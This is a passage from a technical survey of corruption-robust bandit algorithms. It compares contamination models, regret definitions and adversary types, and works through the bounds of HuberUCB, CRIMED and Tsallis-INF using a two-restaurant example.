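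Δ̄ = Δ(1 − ε) − 2εσ

is the gap that remains after contamination. Above 2σ, the required number is log T/((1 − 2ε) log((1 − ε)/ε)), which no longer depends on the gap. At 1 percent contamination and a million rounds, this is about three pulls. However different the arms are, a few observations might all be false, so the learner cannot reject an arm after seeing it once.

Basu and colleagues' algorithm, HuberUCB, achieves logarithmic regret using Huber's estimator. It requires ε and the variances as inputs, and ε must be below 1/5. When the gap is small compared with σ, its regret has the same form as the lower bound, but contamination reduces the gap by more than it does in the lower bound. With β = 4σ and symmetric rewards, the theorem requires Δ(p − ε) > 32σε. In the simulation with outliers around −1,000 and 100, HuberUCB's regret grew logarithmically, while the regret of Exp3 and two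 algorithms for heavy-tailed rewards grew linearly. The simulation used β = σ, a quarter of the smallest value the theorem allows.

Agrawal and colleagues' CRIMED algorithm comes closer to the limit for normal rewards with a known variance. After some initial pulls of every arm, it uses each arm's median to measure how implausible the data would be if the arm were as good as the current leader and contamination had hidden this. It multiplies this measure by the number of times it has pulled the arm, adds the logarithm of that number, and pulls the arm with the lowest result. It therefore keeps trying an arm as long as contamination could explain the arm's poor record. As T grows, the number of times it pulls each worse arm matches the lower bound, including the constant.

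The next table applies the conditions of the three theorems to normal rewards, with 1 percent contamination and a million rounds.

| Algorithm | Estimator | Largest share | Smallest gap covered at ε = 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| crUCB | trimmed mean | below 1/4 | 1.52σ |
| HuberUCB | Huber's, β = 4σ | below 1/5 | 0.34σ |
| CRIMED | median | below 1/2 | 0.025σ |

The last figure is twice the median's bias. No algorithm can improve on it, because at smaller gaps contamination can make two arms with normally distributed rewards look identical. The other two figures reflect both the difficulty of the problem and conservative proofs. Their theorems also cover cases that CRIMED's doesn't, since HuberUCB's requires only finite variance and crUCB's allows a stronger adversary.

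All these guarantees assume that the gaps stay fixed. In a contextual bandit, each round brings new features and therefore new gaps, some of which may be smaller than the bias. Chen, Koehler and colleagues (2021), in *Online and Distribution-Free Robustness*, study this case when each action's expected loss is a weighted sum of its features. A coin with probability ε decides whether a round is corrupted. If it is, an adversary who knows the features, the action and the history reports any loss it likes. For every ε up to 0.499, their algorithm has a regret, measured with the true losses, of order

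σε√(K log(1/ε)) · T

plus terms that grow more slowly than T. With two actions, σ = 0.1 and ε = 1 percent, this is about 0.003 per round, ignoring constants. For the underlying prediction problem, they show that an average error of order εσ is unavoidable.

The linear term depends on the noise σ and not on R, the range of the predictable part of the loss. This matters when R is much larger than σ. For example, a robot arm may need far more torque for some movements than for others, even though the torque for each movement is almost perfectly predictable. Chen and colleagues prove that methods that minimise a convex loss function, including the regression version of Huber's estimator, can have errors that grow with R. Their algorithm instead alternates between fitting by ordinary least squares and reweighting the observations to reduce the influence of suspicious ones. It relies on the corrupted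 rounds being chosen at random, because an adversary that could choose them might falsify the few that contain any information about the model's weights.

### Converting between a fraction and a budget

If 1 percent of the rewards in a million rounds are false, about 10,000 rounds are corrupted. When the false rewards lie between 0 and 1, each corrupted round adds at most 1 to C∞, so C∞ is at most about 10,000. Under random contamination, the number of corrupted rounds varies by about 100 from run to run, so the budget must be slightly above 10,000. An algorithm designed for a budget can therefore handle the contamination, but it gives up some performance to protect against much worse attacks.

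Widening the elimination algorithm's intervals increases its regret in this example. With a budget of 10,000 and the apparent gap of 0.089, the widened version typically drops B after about 288,000 pulls, for a regret of 28,800. Ordinary elimination drops it after about 14,000 pulls, for a regret of 1,400. Ordinary elimination is safe here because the false rewards are spread over the whole run and cannot reverse the order of the two averages.

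The conversion fails in the other direction. A budget of 10,000 is 1 percent of a million rounds, but the adversary may use it all at the start. By the earlier mirror-image argument, the adversary can then hide which arm is better for 100,000 rounds, and the learner's regret is at least 5,000 in one of the two versions. Random contamination at a rate of 1 percent gives regret of about 174, ignoring constants.

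The attack succeeds because the 1 percent corruption rate is an average over the whole run. While the better arm is hidden, the adversary falsifies a tenth of that arm's rewards. An estimator that trims 1 percent from each end cannot correct for that, so it does not protect a learner that relies on it in the first 100,000 rounds. Lykouris and colleagues introduce their model with an adversary who changes "some fraction" of the input, but their budget does not restrict when the changes occur.

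The budget model in turn excludes attacks that a limit on the fraction of corrupted feedback allows. Under a 1 percent limit, the adversary may replace the hundredth reward with −1,000,000. That single change lowers the average of 10,000 observations by 100, and the budget model would allow it only with a budget of a million. If a learner widened its confidence intervals to account for a total corruption of 1,000, they would still be far too narrow, although a median would hardly move.

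Neither model contains the other, because a budget lets the adversary concentrate its corruption in time, while a limit on the share lets it make individual changes as large as it likes. If the learner knows that genuine rewards lie between 0 and 1, it can clip observed rewards to that range, so the adversary no longer benefits from arbitrarily large changes. Every attack that respects the prefix limit then also fits a budget of εT, so limiting the share is the stronger assumption about the adversary. This stronger assumption makes regret of order log T possible with 10,000 false reviews.

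## Is regret counted in true or corrupted rewards?

Fake reviews can lower a restaurant's ratings without changing its food. If building work next door spoils the meal, the low ratings are accurate, and a guide that recommends the restaurant sends its readers to a worse dinner. The same corruption model covers both cases, and the learner may receive exactly the same feedback in both, but regret should count the true rewards in the first case and the corrupted rewards in the second.

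### Four definitions

As before, r_t(a) is the true reward of arm a in round t, r̃_t(a) is the corrupted reward, and a_t is the arm the learner pulls. The literature uses four quantities:

- pseudo-regret in true means, Σ_t (μ* − μ(a_t)), which is the definition used so far;
- realized regret in true rewards, max_a Σ_t (r_t(a) − r_t(a_t));
- regret in corrupted rewards, max_a Σ_t (r̃_t(a) − r̃_t(a_t));
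- regret on uncorrupted rounds, which is the second sum restricted to rounds in which the adversary changed nothing.

Pseudo-regret and realized regret rarely differ by much. When the learner pulls A, its reward equals the benchmark's, so only the pulls of B add noise. A learner that pulls B 1,382 times has a pseudo-regret of 138, and its realized regret typically lies within about 26 of that. B is very unlikely to turn out to be the better arm in hindsight, because A's expected lead over a million rounds is 100,000, with a standard deviation of only 700. Gupta and colleagues prove that a high-probability bound on pseudo-regret carries over to realized regret, with at most an extra logarithmic factor and usually only a constant one.

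Whether to count regret in true or corrupted rewards depends on the application. Ito (2021), in *On Optimal Robustness to Adversarial Corruption in Online Decision Problems*, considers a learner that follows the advice of one of several experts. If someone tampers with the experts' predictions, the learner suffers the consequences, so corrupted rewards are the right measure. True rewards are the right measure when someone falsifies only the learner's record of how the experts did. Amir, Attias and colleagues (2020), in *Prediction with Corrupted Expert Advice*, use true rewards because they have recommender systems in mind, where malicious users distort the feedback but the operator wants to serve the honest users.

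Regret on uncorrupted rounds suits cases in which a corrupted round has no honest user. For example, when a bot runs a search to make an advertisement look unpopular, there is no customer to show the right advertisement to. Gupta and colleagues consider this measure better for click fraud and fake reviews than regret in corrupted rewards. This measure requires counting corrupted rounds instead of adding up the sizes of the changes, which makes no difference when all rewards are 0 or 1.

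### How far apart the measures can be

Suppose the adversary has a budget of 50,000 and continues the earlier attack on the two restaurants for all million rounds, swapping their rewards in 5 percent of rounds so that A and B look equally good. The following table gives the expected regret of three simple learners, ignoring random fluctuations of a few hundred.

| Learner | True rewards | Corrupted rewards | Uncorrupted rounds only |
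|---|---|---|---|
| Always pulls A | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Tosses a fair coin | 50,000 | 0 | 25,000 |
| Always pulls B | 100,000 | 0 | 50,000 |

All three learners do equally well in corrupted rewards, because the two arms are then equally good, but the learner that always pulls B does as badly as possible in true rewards.

The two measures of regret differ by at most 2C∞. If the adversary changes each reward in a round by at most c, the difference between the benchmark arm's reward and the learner's reward changes by at most 2c, and summing over the rounds gives 2C∞. Amir and colleagues use this conversion in their proofs. The bound can't be improved, since 50,000 swaps produce a difference of 100,000 in the last row of the table.

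The table also shows that Exp3's guarantee is consistent with the lower bound from swapping the arms, because the guarantee applies to corrupted rewards and the lower bound to true ones. Exp3 guarantees regret of order √(KT), up to logarithmic factors, however much corruption there is. Swapping the arms forces every learner to have regret of order C∞, which can be far larger.

Gupta and colleagues explain how the two are compatible. On the uncorrupted rounds, a learner that tosses a coin receives 25,000 less than it would have received from A. On the 50,000 swapped rounds, A shows 0 and B shows 1, so the learner receives 25,000 more than it would have from A, which cancels the loss. In Gupta and colleagues' own instance, the adversary swaps rewards of 1 and 0 in half of all rounds, so the loss and the gain are 250,000 each over a million rounds. Exp3 balances its losses and gains in the same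 way. But the gains are worthless if they come from fake reviews, and on uncorrupted rounds no algorithm can guarantee regret below order C∞.

Exp3 does have a regret guarantee in true rewards, of order √(KT) + 2C∞. In the running example, with a corruption budget of 1,000, this is about 3,400, ignoring constants and logarithms. The drawback is that the √(KT) term remains even if all the feedback is genuine.

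### Why the optimal rate changes

Regret in true rewards and regret in corrupted rewards differ by at most 2C∞. This difference can account for all of the unavoidable regret in true rewards, which is also of order C∞. When regret is counted in corrupted rewards, the effect of corruption may grow much more slowly than C∞.

Prediction with expert advice shows this most clearly. In each round, the learner chooses one of N experts and then sees how all of them did. Papers on this problem usually use losses, where a loss is 1 minus a reward, but this doesn't affect regret. Since the learner doesn't have to try bad experts to learn about them, its regret without corruption is of order log N/Δ and stops growing as the run gets longer. With ten experts, the best of which is 0.1 better than the others (Δ = 0.1), log N/Δ is about 23.

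Amir and colleagues prove that the optimal regret in true losses is of order

log N/Δ + C∞.

The second term is unavoidable for the same reason as in bandits. The multiplicative weights algorithm, also called Hedge, achieves the bound. It gives each expert a probability proportional to exp(−η_t L), where L is the expert's total observed loss and the step size η_t is proportional to 1/√t.

A small change to this algorithm makes it much less robust. The learner can multiply each expert's previous probability by exp(−η_t ℓ), where ℓ is the latest loss, and rescale, instead of applying the current step size to the total loss. The two versions are identical when the step size is constant, but when it decreases, the second version gives early rounds more weight.

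Suppose there are two experts with a gap of 0.1, and the adversary makes the worse one look better by 1 in each of the first 1,000 rounds. In the first version, the better expert makes up 0.1 per round and catches up after another 10,000 rounds, by which time the regret is about 1,100. In the second version, later rounds count for less than early ones, so the better expert doesn't catch up until about round 121,000, and the regret reaches about 12,100. Amir and colleagues prove that the second version's regret can be of order C∞/Δ even when the number of experts is fixed.

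Ito shows that the optimal regret in corrupted losses is of order

log N/Δ + √(C∞ log N/Δ).

With ten experts, a gap of 0.1 and a budget of 1,000, the corruption term is about 152, ignoring constants, if regret is counted in corrupted losses, and 1,000 if it is counted in true losses. With a budget of 100,000, the terms are about 1,517 and 100,000. That budget is enough for the adversary to hide the gap in all one million rounds, and Ito's term for corrupted losses reaches √(T log N), the optimal rate when all losses are adversarial.

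The square root comes from a tradeoff in how large a gap the adversary leaves between the experts' corrupted losses. With no gap, every choice is equally good and the learner has no regret in those losses, but a large gap lets the learner find the best expert quickly. The adversary does the most harm by leaving a small gap that the learner can barely detect before the budget runs out.

In the example, a budget of 1,000 lets the adversary shrink the gap for about C∞/Δ = 10,000 rounds. Detecting a gap of Δ′ among N experts takes about log N/Δ′² rounds, so the adversary should choose Δ′ ≈ 0.015 to make detection take about that long. A learner that picks wrong experts for all 10,000 rounds has a regret of about 152 in corrupted losses and 1,000 in true losses, where each wrong choice adds 0.1. Ito's lower bound uses this construction.

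A bound of Ito's form in corrupted losses implies Amir and colleagues' bound in true losses. The geometric mean of two numbers is at most their average, so √(C∞ log N/Δ) is at most (C∞ + log N/Δ)/2, and converting to true losses adds only 2C∞. The reverse implication fails because converting a bound of order log N/Δ + C∞ to corrupted losses leaves the C∞ term in place. Ito therefore calls the square-root bound stronger, though each bound is optimal for the regret measure it uses.

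### The self-bounding condition

The proof of the upper bound relies on a condition that Zimmert and Seldin (2021) introduced for bandits in *Tsallis-INF*. Let R̃ be the expected regret in corrupted rewards and n(a) the expected number of times the learner pulls arm a. An environment satisfies the self-bounding condition with constant M if, for every algorithm,

R̃ ≥ Σ_a Δ(a) n(a) − M.

The sum on the right is the regret in true means. By the conversion, corruption of at most C∞ satisfies the condition with M = 2C∞. If R̃ is small, the condition ensures that the learner hasn't pulled bad arms often, but large regret may have many causes.

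The other ingredient is an upper bound that improves when the learner pulls bad arms less often. For two arms, some algorithms satisfy

R̃ ≤ √(A·n),

up to constants and smaller terms, where n is the expected number of pulls of the worse arm. For Hedge with a suitable step size, A is log N, and for a good bandit algorithm it is log T. This inequality holds for every sequence of rewards, so the adversary can't break it.

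Together, the two inequalities give Δn − 2C∞ ≤ √(A·n). The left side grows faster with n than the right, so this bounds n and therefore R̃.

In the running example with bandit feedback, A = log T is about 13.8. Without corruption, the inequality gives n ≤ 1,382 and R̃ ≤ 138, the same figures as the earlier estimate for ordinary bandits. With a budget of 1,000, it gives n ≤ 26,000 and R̃ ≤ 600. The regret in true means is 0.1 for each pull of B, or at most 2,600, which is exactly 2C∞ more than the bound on R̃. When C∞ is large, n is at most about 2C∞/Δ, and substituting this into √(A·n) gives a bound on R̃ of order √(A C∞/Δ). The published proofs combine the inequalities slightly differently. They add a multiple of the self-bounding condition to the upper bound and choose the best multiple at the end.

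The condition also covers uncorrupted environments where the arms' means move up and down together. If both restaurants get lower ratings in winter but the gap between them stays at 0.1, the condition holds with M = 0. In Zimmert and Seldin's simulations of such environments, UCB1 and Thompson sampling, two standard algorithms for stochastic bandits, had almost linear regret.

### Tsallis-INF

Zimmert and Seldin's algorithm, Tsallis-INF, satisfies the required upper bound for bandits. Because the learner sees only the loss of the arm it pulls, it divides this loss by the probability with which it pulled the arm and adds the result to the arm's estimated total L̂(a). On average, the estimate is correct. The learner then pulls arm a with probability

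4/(η_t(L̂(a) − x))²,

where the step size η_t is 2/√t and the number x makes the probabilities add up to 1. Exp3 uses an exponential function of the estimated total instead.

If the rewards are genuine, B's total loss exceeds A's by about Δt after t rounds, and the formula gives B a probability of about 1/(Δ²t). In the running example, the learner pulls B about once every 1,000 rounds near round 100,000. Over the whole run, these probabilities add up to about log T/Δ², the number of pulls needed to tell the arms apart. The algorithm never drops an arm or estimates the gaps.

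Against an adversary that commits before the learner draws its action, the expected regret of Tsallis-INF in corrupted rewards is of order

Σ log T/Δ(a) + √(C∞ Σ log T/Δ(a)),

where the sums run over the worse arms. The same algorithm has regret of order √(KT) on arbitrary rewards, and it needs to know neither C∞ nor T.

With a budget of 1,000, the two terms are about 138 and 372 for the two restaurants. Including the theorem's constants, the total is about 2,000 for a version of the algorithm with lower-variance loss estimates. That version's guarantee for arbitrary rewards is about 3,100. Converting the bound of 2,000 to true rewards adds another 2,000, for a total of about 4,000. The elimination algorithm with widened intervals had a bound of 10,960 in true rewards even though it was given the budget, but that bound holds with high probability, not only on average.

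Zimmert and Seldin's proof assumes that a single arm was best before the corruption. Their experiments suggested that this assumption is unnecessary, and Ito reports a later analysis that removes it. Another limitation is that the bound depends only on the total corruption. If the adversary may alter a fixed share of each arm's rewards, C∞ grows with T and the bound grows like √T (ignoring the logarithm), even if the adversary can never hide which arm is better. Zimmert and Seldin left open whether the algorithm has logarithmic regret in that case.

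Masoudian and Seldin (2021), in *Improved Analysis of the Tsallis-INF Algorithm in Stochastically Constrained Adversarial Bandits*, reduced the logarithm in the corruption term. For two arms, their version is of order

√((C∞/Δ) log(ΔT/C∞)),

where the logarithm counts as 1 if it would be smaller. In the running example, this lowers the term from 372 to 215 at a budget of 1,000. With all constants included, the improvement is smaller, from about 2,000 to 1,880 for the whole bound.

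The bound can be improved because Zimmert and Seldin's calculation omits the constraint that the probability of pulling an arm can't exceed 1. Without this constraint, the worst case includes more early pulls of B than are possible, and early mistakes add the most to the bound. The refinement matters more as corruption increases. At a budget of 100,000, which is ΔT, the older corruption term is about 3,700, more than double the √(KT) rate of 1,414 for adversarial rewards. The refined term is 1,000, so the bound for corrupted rewards transitions smoothly to the bound for adversarial ones.

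For bandits, Ito proves a lower bound of order K/Δ + √(C∞K/Δ) when all suboptimal arms have the same gap Δ and the run is long enough. This matches the original Tsallis-INF bound up to logarithmic factors, so the square-root term is nearly optimal.

The square root in Tsallis-INF's bound is compatible with a lower bound by Lykouris, Mirrokni and Paes Leme, which Gupta and colleagues cite, because the two results concern different kinds of regret. The lower bound covers any algorithm whose regret is close to logarithmic when the rewards are genuine, and it shows that such an algorithm's regret in corrupted rewards can be almost of order C∞. This is realized regret, whose benchmark is the arm that turned out best in the particular run. Tsallis-INF's bound is on the average regret over runs, with the same benchmark arm for all of them. An adversary that reacts to the learner can make different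 arms best in different runs, so the expected realized regret may be much larger than this average. Zimmert and Seldin use the same distinction to reconcile their algorithm with a similar impossibility result by Auer and Chiang.

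## What does the adversary know about the past and the noise?

An adversary that observes the learner can wait for a good moment to attack and save its budget when noise has already misled the learner. Corruption models differ in how much the adversary can observe. A weak adversary fixes the corruption of every arm before the learner draws its arm for the round. Depending on the model, it may know nothing about the run, or it may know the past, the learner's current probabilities, and even the current round's rewards before corruption.

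### Four levels of information

An oblivious adversary chooses all its corruptions before the run starts. If it knows the algorithm, it can still carry out the early attack on Successive Elimination. The algorithm alternates between the arms, so the adversary can plan to set A's observed reward to 0 each time A is pulled in the first 886 rounds. Proofs are simplest for this type of adversary because its corruptions don't depend on the random rewards or the learner's random choices, so standard inequalities for sums of independent variables still apply.

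An adaptive adversary also knows which arms the learner has pulled and which rewards it has seen. It can stop as soon as the learner drops A, or resume when the learner's estimates begin to recover. It can also exploit how the learner reacts to data. BARBAR, the algorithm of Gupta and colleagues, works in epochs and uses the rewards of one epoch to set the length of the next, which can vary by a factor of K. *A Near-optimal, Scalable and Parallelizable Framework for Stochastic Bandits* points out that an adversary may manipulate this length to make the learner pull bad arms more often. That paper's algorithm uses epoch lengths that don't depend on the rewards.

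Against an adaptive adversary, the corruption in one round depends on earlier choices, so the amounts that reach the learner are not independent. Proofs therefore use martingales, which are running totals whose next change averages zero given the past. If the learner pulls an arm with probability q and the adversary plans to change that arm's reward by c, the learner receives qc of corruption on average. The differences between the corruption it actually receives and qc add up to a martingale, which rarely gets far from zero.

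Lykouris and colleagues apply this argument to the slow copy of their elimination algorithm, which receives about one unit of corruption on average. With probability at least 1 − δ, it receives at most log(1/δ) + 3 units while it is still comparing arms, however the adversary reacts. For a failure probability of one in a million, this is about 17 units. The corresponding figure would be about 9 if the adversary had to pick 1,000 rounds in advance and change a reward by 1 in each, so adaptivity does little extra harm to the learner here.

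An adversary that knows the history can often work out the learner's current action probabilities. Zhao, Zhou and Gu (2021) note in *Linear Contextual Bandits with Adversarial Corruptions* that an adversary with all the previous information may predict the learner's policy for the round, but not the action if the policy is randomized. The probabilities give the adversary new information when the learner has kept earlier random choices secret, such as which copy of an algorithm it used in each round.

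Knowing the probabilities helps the adversary choose which rounds to corrupt. Suppose the learner tosses a fair coin in each of the first 886 rounds instead of alternating. To ensure that the learner sees only zeros from A, the adversary has to change about 532 rewards, and the learner sees only about half of those changes. If the probabilities vary, the adversary can save its budget for rounds in which the learner is likely to choose A. When an arm's probability is 1, the adversary effectively knows the action.

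The proof must then allow the corruption to depend on the probabilities. Once the probabilities and the corruption are fixed, the arm is still drawn independently of the corruption. The learner's expected loss in a round is therefore the average of the arms' corrupted losses, weighted by the learner's probabilities. Ito states this identity, which fails if the adversary can see the arm.

The best-informed weak adversary also sees the reward that each arm would give in the current round. Lykouris et al., Gupta et al. and Zhao et al. all allow this. In Zhao et al.'s protocol, the environment has to generate noise for every available action before the adversary acts, even though there may be infinitely many actions and the learner observes only one reward.

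An adversary that sees the rewards can coordinate its changes to the two arms. Without seeing them, it can still make the restaurants look alike by showing 0 for A and 1 for B in a random eleventh of the rounds. Each of these rounds uses one unit of C∞ unless A's reward was already 0 and B's already 1. Averaged over all rounds, this uses 0.073 units per round, so a budget of 1,000 lasts 13,750 rounds. With the swaps described earlier, which use only 0.05 units per round, the same budget lasts 20,000 rounds, but the adversary has to know when A's reward is 1 and B's is 0.

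Corruption can now depend on the noise, so a proof can't treat the corrupted rewards as independent draws with shifted means. Gupta and colleagues split an arm's total reward in an epoch into genuine rewards and corruption. An ordinary inequality covers the genuine part. A martingale inequality covers the corruption, because the adversary still acts before the learner draws its arm. With high probability, the arm's average is off by at most

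2C_m/N_m

plus a margin for chance, where C_m is the corruption in epoch m and N_m is the length of the epoch. The number of times the learner pulled the arm doesn't appear in this term. An arm that gets a tenth of the pulls also receives about a tenth of the corruption planned for it, so its average is no easier to shift than any other arm's.

### Choosing which rewards to falsify

Seeing the rewards helps the adversary even more when the model limits the share of false rewards. Under random contamination, the two restaurants become indistinguishable when 1/11 of the reviews, or about 9 percent, are false. Many of these false reviews change nothing, because 40 percent of A's false 0s replace a genuine 0 and half of B's false 1s replace a genuine 1.

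Suppose instead that the adversary sees the genuine reviews and chooses which ones to alter, up to a share ε for each restaurant. It changes only A's good reviews and B's bad ones. The two restaurants look the same when

0.6 − ε = 0.5 + ε,

which gives ε = 5 percent. The difference is already large at 4 percent. Random contamination then leaves an apparent gap of 0.056 and a regret of about 440, ignoring constants, whereas chosen contamination leaves a gap of 0.02 and a regret of about 3,450.

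Even a perfect detector of false reviews would not fully undo the damage. When the adversary replaces 5 percent of A's reviews, it replaces good ones, so only 55 of every 95 untouched reviews (57.9 percent) are good. With random contamination, the untouched reviews are 60 percent good on average.

The adversary's advantage comes from choosing which rewards to corrupt, not from knowing the rewards alone. *Best Arm Identification for Contaminated Bandits* (Altschuler, Brunel and Malek, 2018) separates these two abilities by defining three adversaries. In all three, each observation is corrupted with probability ε, and the learner compares arms by their medians.

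- The oblivious adversary chooses the distributions of all false values in advance.
- The prescient adversary chooses false values with knowledge of every genuine reward, past and future, and of which observations will be corrupted. This describes someone who has read a complete dataset before its release to the learner.
- The malicious adversary can also make corruption more likely for some reward values than for others, like a hacker who tries harder to reach certain records.

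The oblivious and prescient adversaries can each shift the median of the observed rewards by up to ε/(2(1 − ε)), measured in quantiles of the genuine rewards, while the malicious adversary can shift it by up to ε. At ε = 5 percent, the observed median can be the 52.6th percentile of the genuine rewards under the first two adversaries and the 55th under the malicious one. For normally distributed rewards with standard deviation σ, the corresponding errors are 0.066σ and 0.126σ.

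Knowing the future doesn't help the adversary here, because the best way to raise the median is to make every corrupted observation very large, whatever the other rewards are. The malicious adversary does better because it can choose to corrupt only rewards below the median. When the corrupted rewards are chosen at random, about half are already above the median, and raising those doesn't change it.

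Statisticians have asked a related question about samples that the learner doesn't collect interactively. *Adaptive and oblivious statistical adversaries are equivalent* (2024) proves that, in its framework, an adversary that alters a share η of a sample after seeing it is equivalent to one that never sees the sample but may replace the underlying distribution with any other within total variation distance η. For the restaurants, replacing the distributions also takes 5 percent, since the adversary can change both probabilities to 0.55. Blanc, Lange and colleagues (2021), in *On the power of adaptivity in statistical adversaries*, had already shown such an equivalence between adaptive and oblivious adversaries for a broad class of algorithms, and for all algorithms when the adversary can only add data.

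Even when adversaries are equivalent in this sense, the amount of data a learner needs can differ between them. *The Full Landscape of Robust Mean Testing* (2023) reports sharp separations between adaptive and oblivious contamination for tests of a distribution's mean. However, *On the Sample Complexity of Robust Binary Hypothesis Testing* (2026) shows that deciding between two given distributions requires comparable sample sizes under both, after a slight rescaling of the contamination rate. None of these results transfers directly to bandits, where false rewards also influence which data the learner collects next.

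### When the amount of corruption is random

An adaptive adversary may introduce different amounts of corruption in different runs, because its decisions depend on random rewards and on the learner's random choices. Suppose it attacks only if A's first nine rewards are all 1, which happens in about 1 percent of runs, and then introduces 10,000 units of corruption. C∞ is 10,000 in those runs and 0 in all others, so it averages about 100.

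If an adversary attacks in 1 percent of runs, with 10,000 units of corruption each time, a guarantee based on a fixed budget must use 10,000 units for every run. The bound of Gupta and colleagues uses the realized corruption, so its corruption term is zero in the 99 percent of runs without an attack. Their bound on expected regret contains the average of C∞, here 100, multiplied by the number of arms. For two arms, this term is about 200 instead of 20,000, ignoring constants.

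The proof cannot select the runs with a given amount of corruption and treat that amount as a constant. In the example, the runs with 10,000 units are exactly those in which A started with nine good rewards, so A's genuine rewards are no longer typical draws with a mean of 0.6. The bound of 2C_m/N_m avoids this problem because it treats C_m as random and holds with high probability over all runs, whatever value C_m takes.

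### A benchmark that does not react

If regret is measured in true means, the benchmark is the same in every run. Always choosing A has a mean reward of 0.6 per round, or 600,000 over a million rounds, whatever the learner and the adversary do. If regret is measured in corrupted rewards, the benchmark depends on the adversary's behaviour, which depends on what the learner did.

Suppose a rival sabotages restaurant A's meals whenever the website recommended A to the previous diner. A learner that always recommends B never triggers the sabotage. It earns about 500,000, while A's recorded rewards add up to about 600,000, so its regret in corrupted rewards is about 100,000. But if the learner had always recommended A, the rival would have ruined every meal after the first, and the learner would have earned close to nothing. B was therefore the better choice against this rival, even though the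 learner's regret is large.

If the rival only posted fake reviews, 100,000 would correctly measure what the diners lost. But when corruption affects the outcomes themselves, regret in corrupted rewards compares the learner with a total it might never have been able to earn. A small budget limits this problem because an arm's corrupted total always stays within C∞ of its true total. With a budget of 1,000, the learner's choices can change the benchmark arm's corrupted total by at most 2,000.

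### Corrupting a reward or its mean

An adversary can also change an arm's distribution before the reward is drawn. In *Efficient and Optimal Policy Gradient Algorithm for Corrupted Multi-armed Bandits*, the adversary knows the history and the learner's probabilities and shifts the arms' means. The corruption in each round is the largest of these shifts. Setting both restaurants' means to 0.55 adds 0.05 of corruption per round, the same as the swaps, but the adversary doesn't need to see any rewards.

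The paper considers this model more general because any rule for altering realized rewards produces some new reward distribution. It also describes the limit on corruption as looser. For instance, changing some of A's ones to zeros and equally many zeros to ones counts against a budget for realized changes but leaves the mean unchanged.

If the budget must hold in every run, however, the new model doesn't quite include the old one. Suppose an adversary has a budget of one unit and uses it to turn A's next good review into a bad one. Until a good review arrives, A is certain to show 0, so its mean is 0.6 lower and the mean-based measure grows by 0.6 per round. The total averages 1 under both measures. But in 6.4 percent of runs, A's first three reviews are bad anyway, and the mean-based total reaches 1.8, above the budget, before the adversary has changed any review.

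### Conflicting names

Authors use different names for the same type of adversary, and sometimes use one name for different types. The table shows what several papers call each type.

| Source | Fixes everything before the run | Reacts to the past but doesn't see the current action | Sees the current action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lykouris and colleagues | – | adaptive | – |
| Ito | – | oblivious corruption | targeted corruption |
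| Wang and colleagues | weak, oblivious | medium, adaptive-online | strong, adaptive-offline |
| *Nearly Minimax Optimal Regret for Adversarial Linear Bandits with Strong Corruptions* | – | weak | strong |

In Ito's "oblivious corruption", the adversary does not know the learner's current action but may know the losses and the learner's probabilities. The term therefore covers the adversary that Lykouris and colleagues call adaptive. "Weak" is also ambiguous, since Wang and colleagues use it only for an adversary that cannot react at all.

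*Corruption-Robust Linear Bandits* (2024) describes the weak and the strong adversary as the same adaptive adversary, which uses the history to set a corruption for every action. It distinguishes the two by how it counts the corruption.

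## What changes when the adversary sees the action first?

A learner that randomizes can hide its next action from the adversary, but this helps only if the adversary has to act before the draw, as a weak adversary must. A strong adversary sees which arm the learner pulled before deciding whether to falsify the reward. Wang and colleagues describe one round of each protocol as follows.

| Step | Weak adversary | Strong adversary |
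|---|---|---|
| 1 | The environment draws a reward for every arm. | The learner pulls an arm. |
| 2 | The adversary sees these rewards and sets a corrupted reward for every arm. | The environment draws a reward for that arm. |
| 3 | The learner pulls an arm. | The adversary sees the arm and its reward and sets a corrupted reward. |
| 4 | The learner sees the corrupted reward of its arm. | The learner sees the corrupted reward. |

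The strong measure of corruption counts only changes to the arm that the learner pulls:

C = Σ_t |r̃_t(a_t) − r_t(a_t)|

C is never larger than C∞, which adds up the largest change planned in each round. In the earlier attack on a learner that tosses a fair coin for 886 rounds, C∞ is about 532 and C is about 266, because the learner sees about half of the changes.

### One adversary, two measures

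*Corruption-Robust Linear Bandits* shows that the difference in timing is equivalent to a difference in how corruption is counted. A strong adversary follows a rule that maps the history and the pulled arm to a change in the reward. It can apply this rule to every arm before the learner draws one, and so plan its changes in advance. For the two restaurants, the plan for the next round might be to show a 0 if the learner pulls A and the diner is satisfied, and to change nothing if the learner pulls B. Once the learner has pulled an arm, the adversary does what it planned for that arm.

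The learner then sees exactly what it would have seen if the adversary had waited, so seeing the action doesn't let the adversary make any change that it couldn't have planned in advance. But a strong adversary's corruption is measured only by the change it carries out, while a weak adversary's is measured by the largest change in its plan, whichever arm the learner pulls.

Since C is at most C∞, any guarantee in terms of C also holds against a weak adversary with the same budget. *Robust Thompson Sampling Algorithms Against Reward Poisoning Attacks* (Xu, Wang and Singh, 2024) studies only the strong adversary, partly because algorithms that withstand it can be used to build algorithms for the weak one. A guarantee in terms of C∞ doesn't carry over to the strong adversary, because an attack with a small C can have a very large C∞.

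### How random sampling dilutes corruption

A weak adversary's corruption reaches the learner only when the learner pulls the corrupted arm. This is why the term 2C_m/N_m in Gupta and colleagues' error bound doesn't depend on how often the learner pulls the arm.

The algorithm pulls a given arm with a fixed probability q in each of the N_m rounds of epoch m, so the expected number of pulls is n = qN_m. It estimates the arm's mean by dividing the total reward observed from that arm by n.

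1. With high probability, the genuine rewards alone would give an estimate within √(3 log(4/β)/n) of the true mean, where β is the permitted probability of failure.
2. If the adversary plans to change the arm's reward by c in some round, the learner receives qc on average. Over the epoch, the planned changes add up to at most C_m in size, so the learner receives at most qC_m on average. Dividing by n = qN_m gives C_m/N_m, and q cancels.
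3. The learner may be unlucky and pull the arm in more of the corrupted rounds than average. The excess is a martingale whose total variance is at most qC_m. An inequality due to Freedman limits it, with high probability, to another qC_m plus log(4/β).

The third step accounts for the factor of 2. With probability at least 1 − β, and if n is not too small, the estimate differs from the true mean by at most

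2C_m/N_m + √(4 log(4/β)/n).

Suppose arm A did badly in an earlier epoch, so the learner now pulls it in only a tenth of 10,000 rounds. A weak adversary with a budget of 1,000 turns 1,000 of A's good rewards into bad ones. It can't know in which rounds the learner will pull A, so only about 100 of these changes fall on A's 1,000 pulls. A's observed average drops from 0.6 to about 0.5, a shift equal to the budget divided by the number of rounds. If the learner had pulled A in half of the rounds, about 500 changes would have fallen on 5,000 pulls, and the shift would have been the same.

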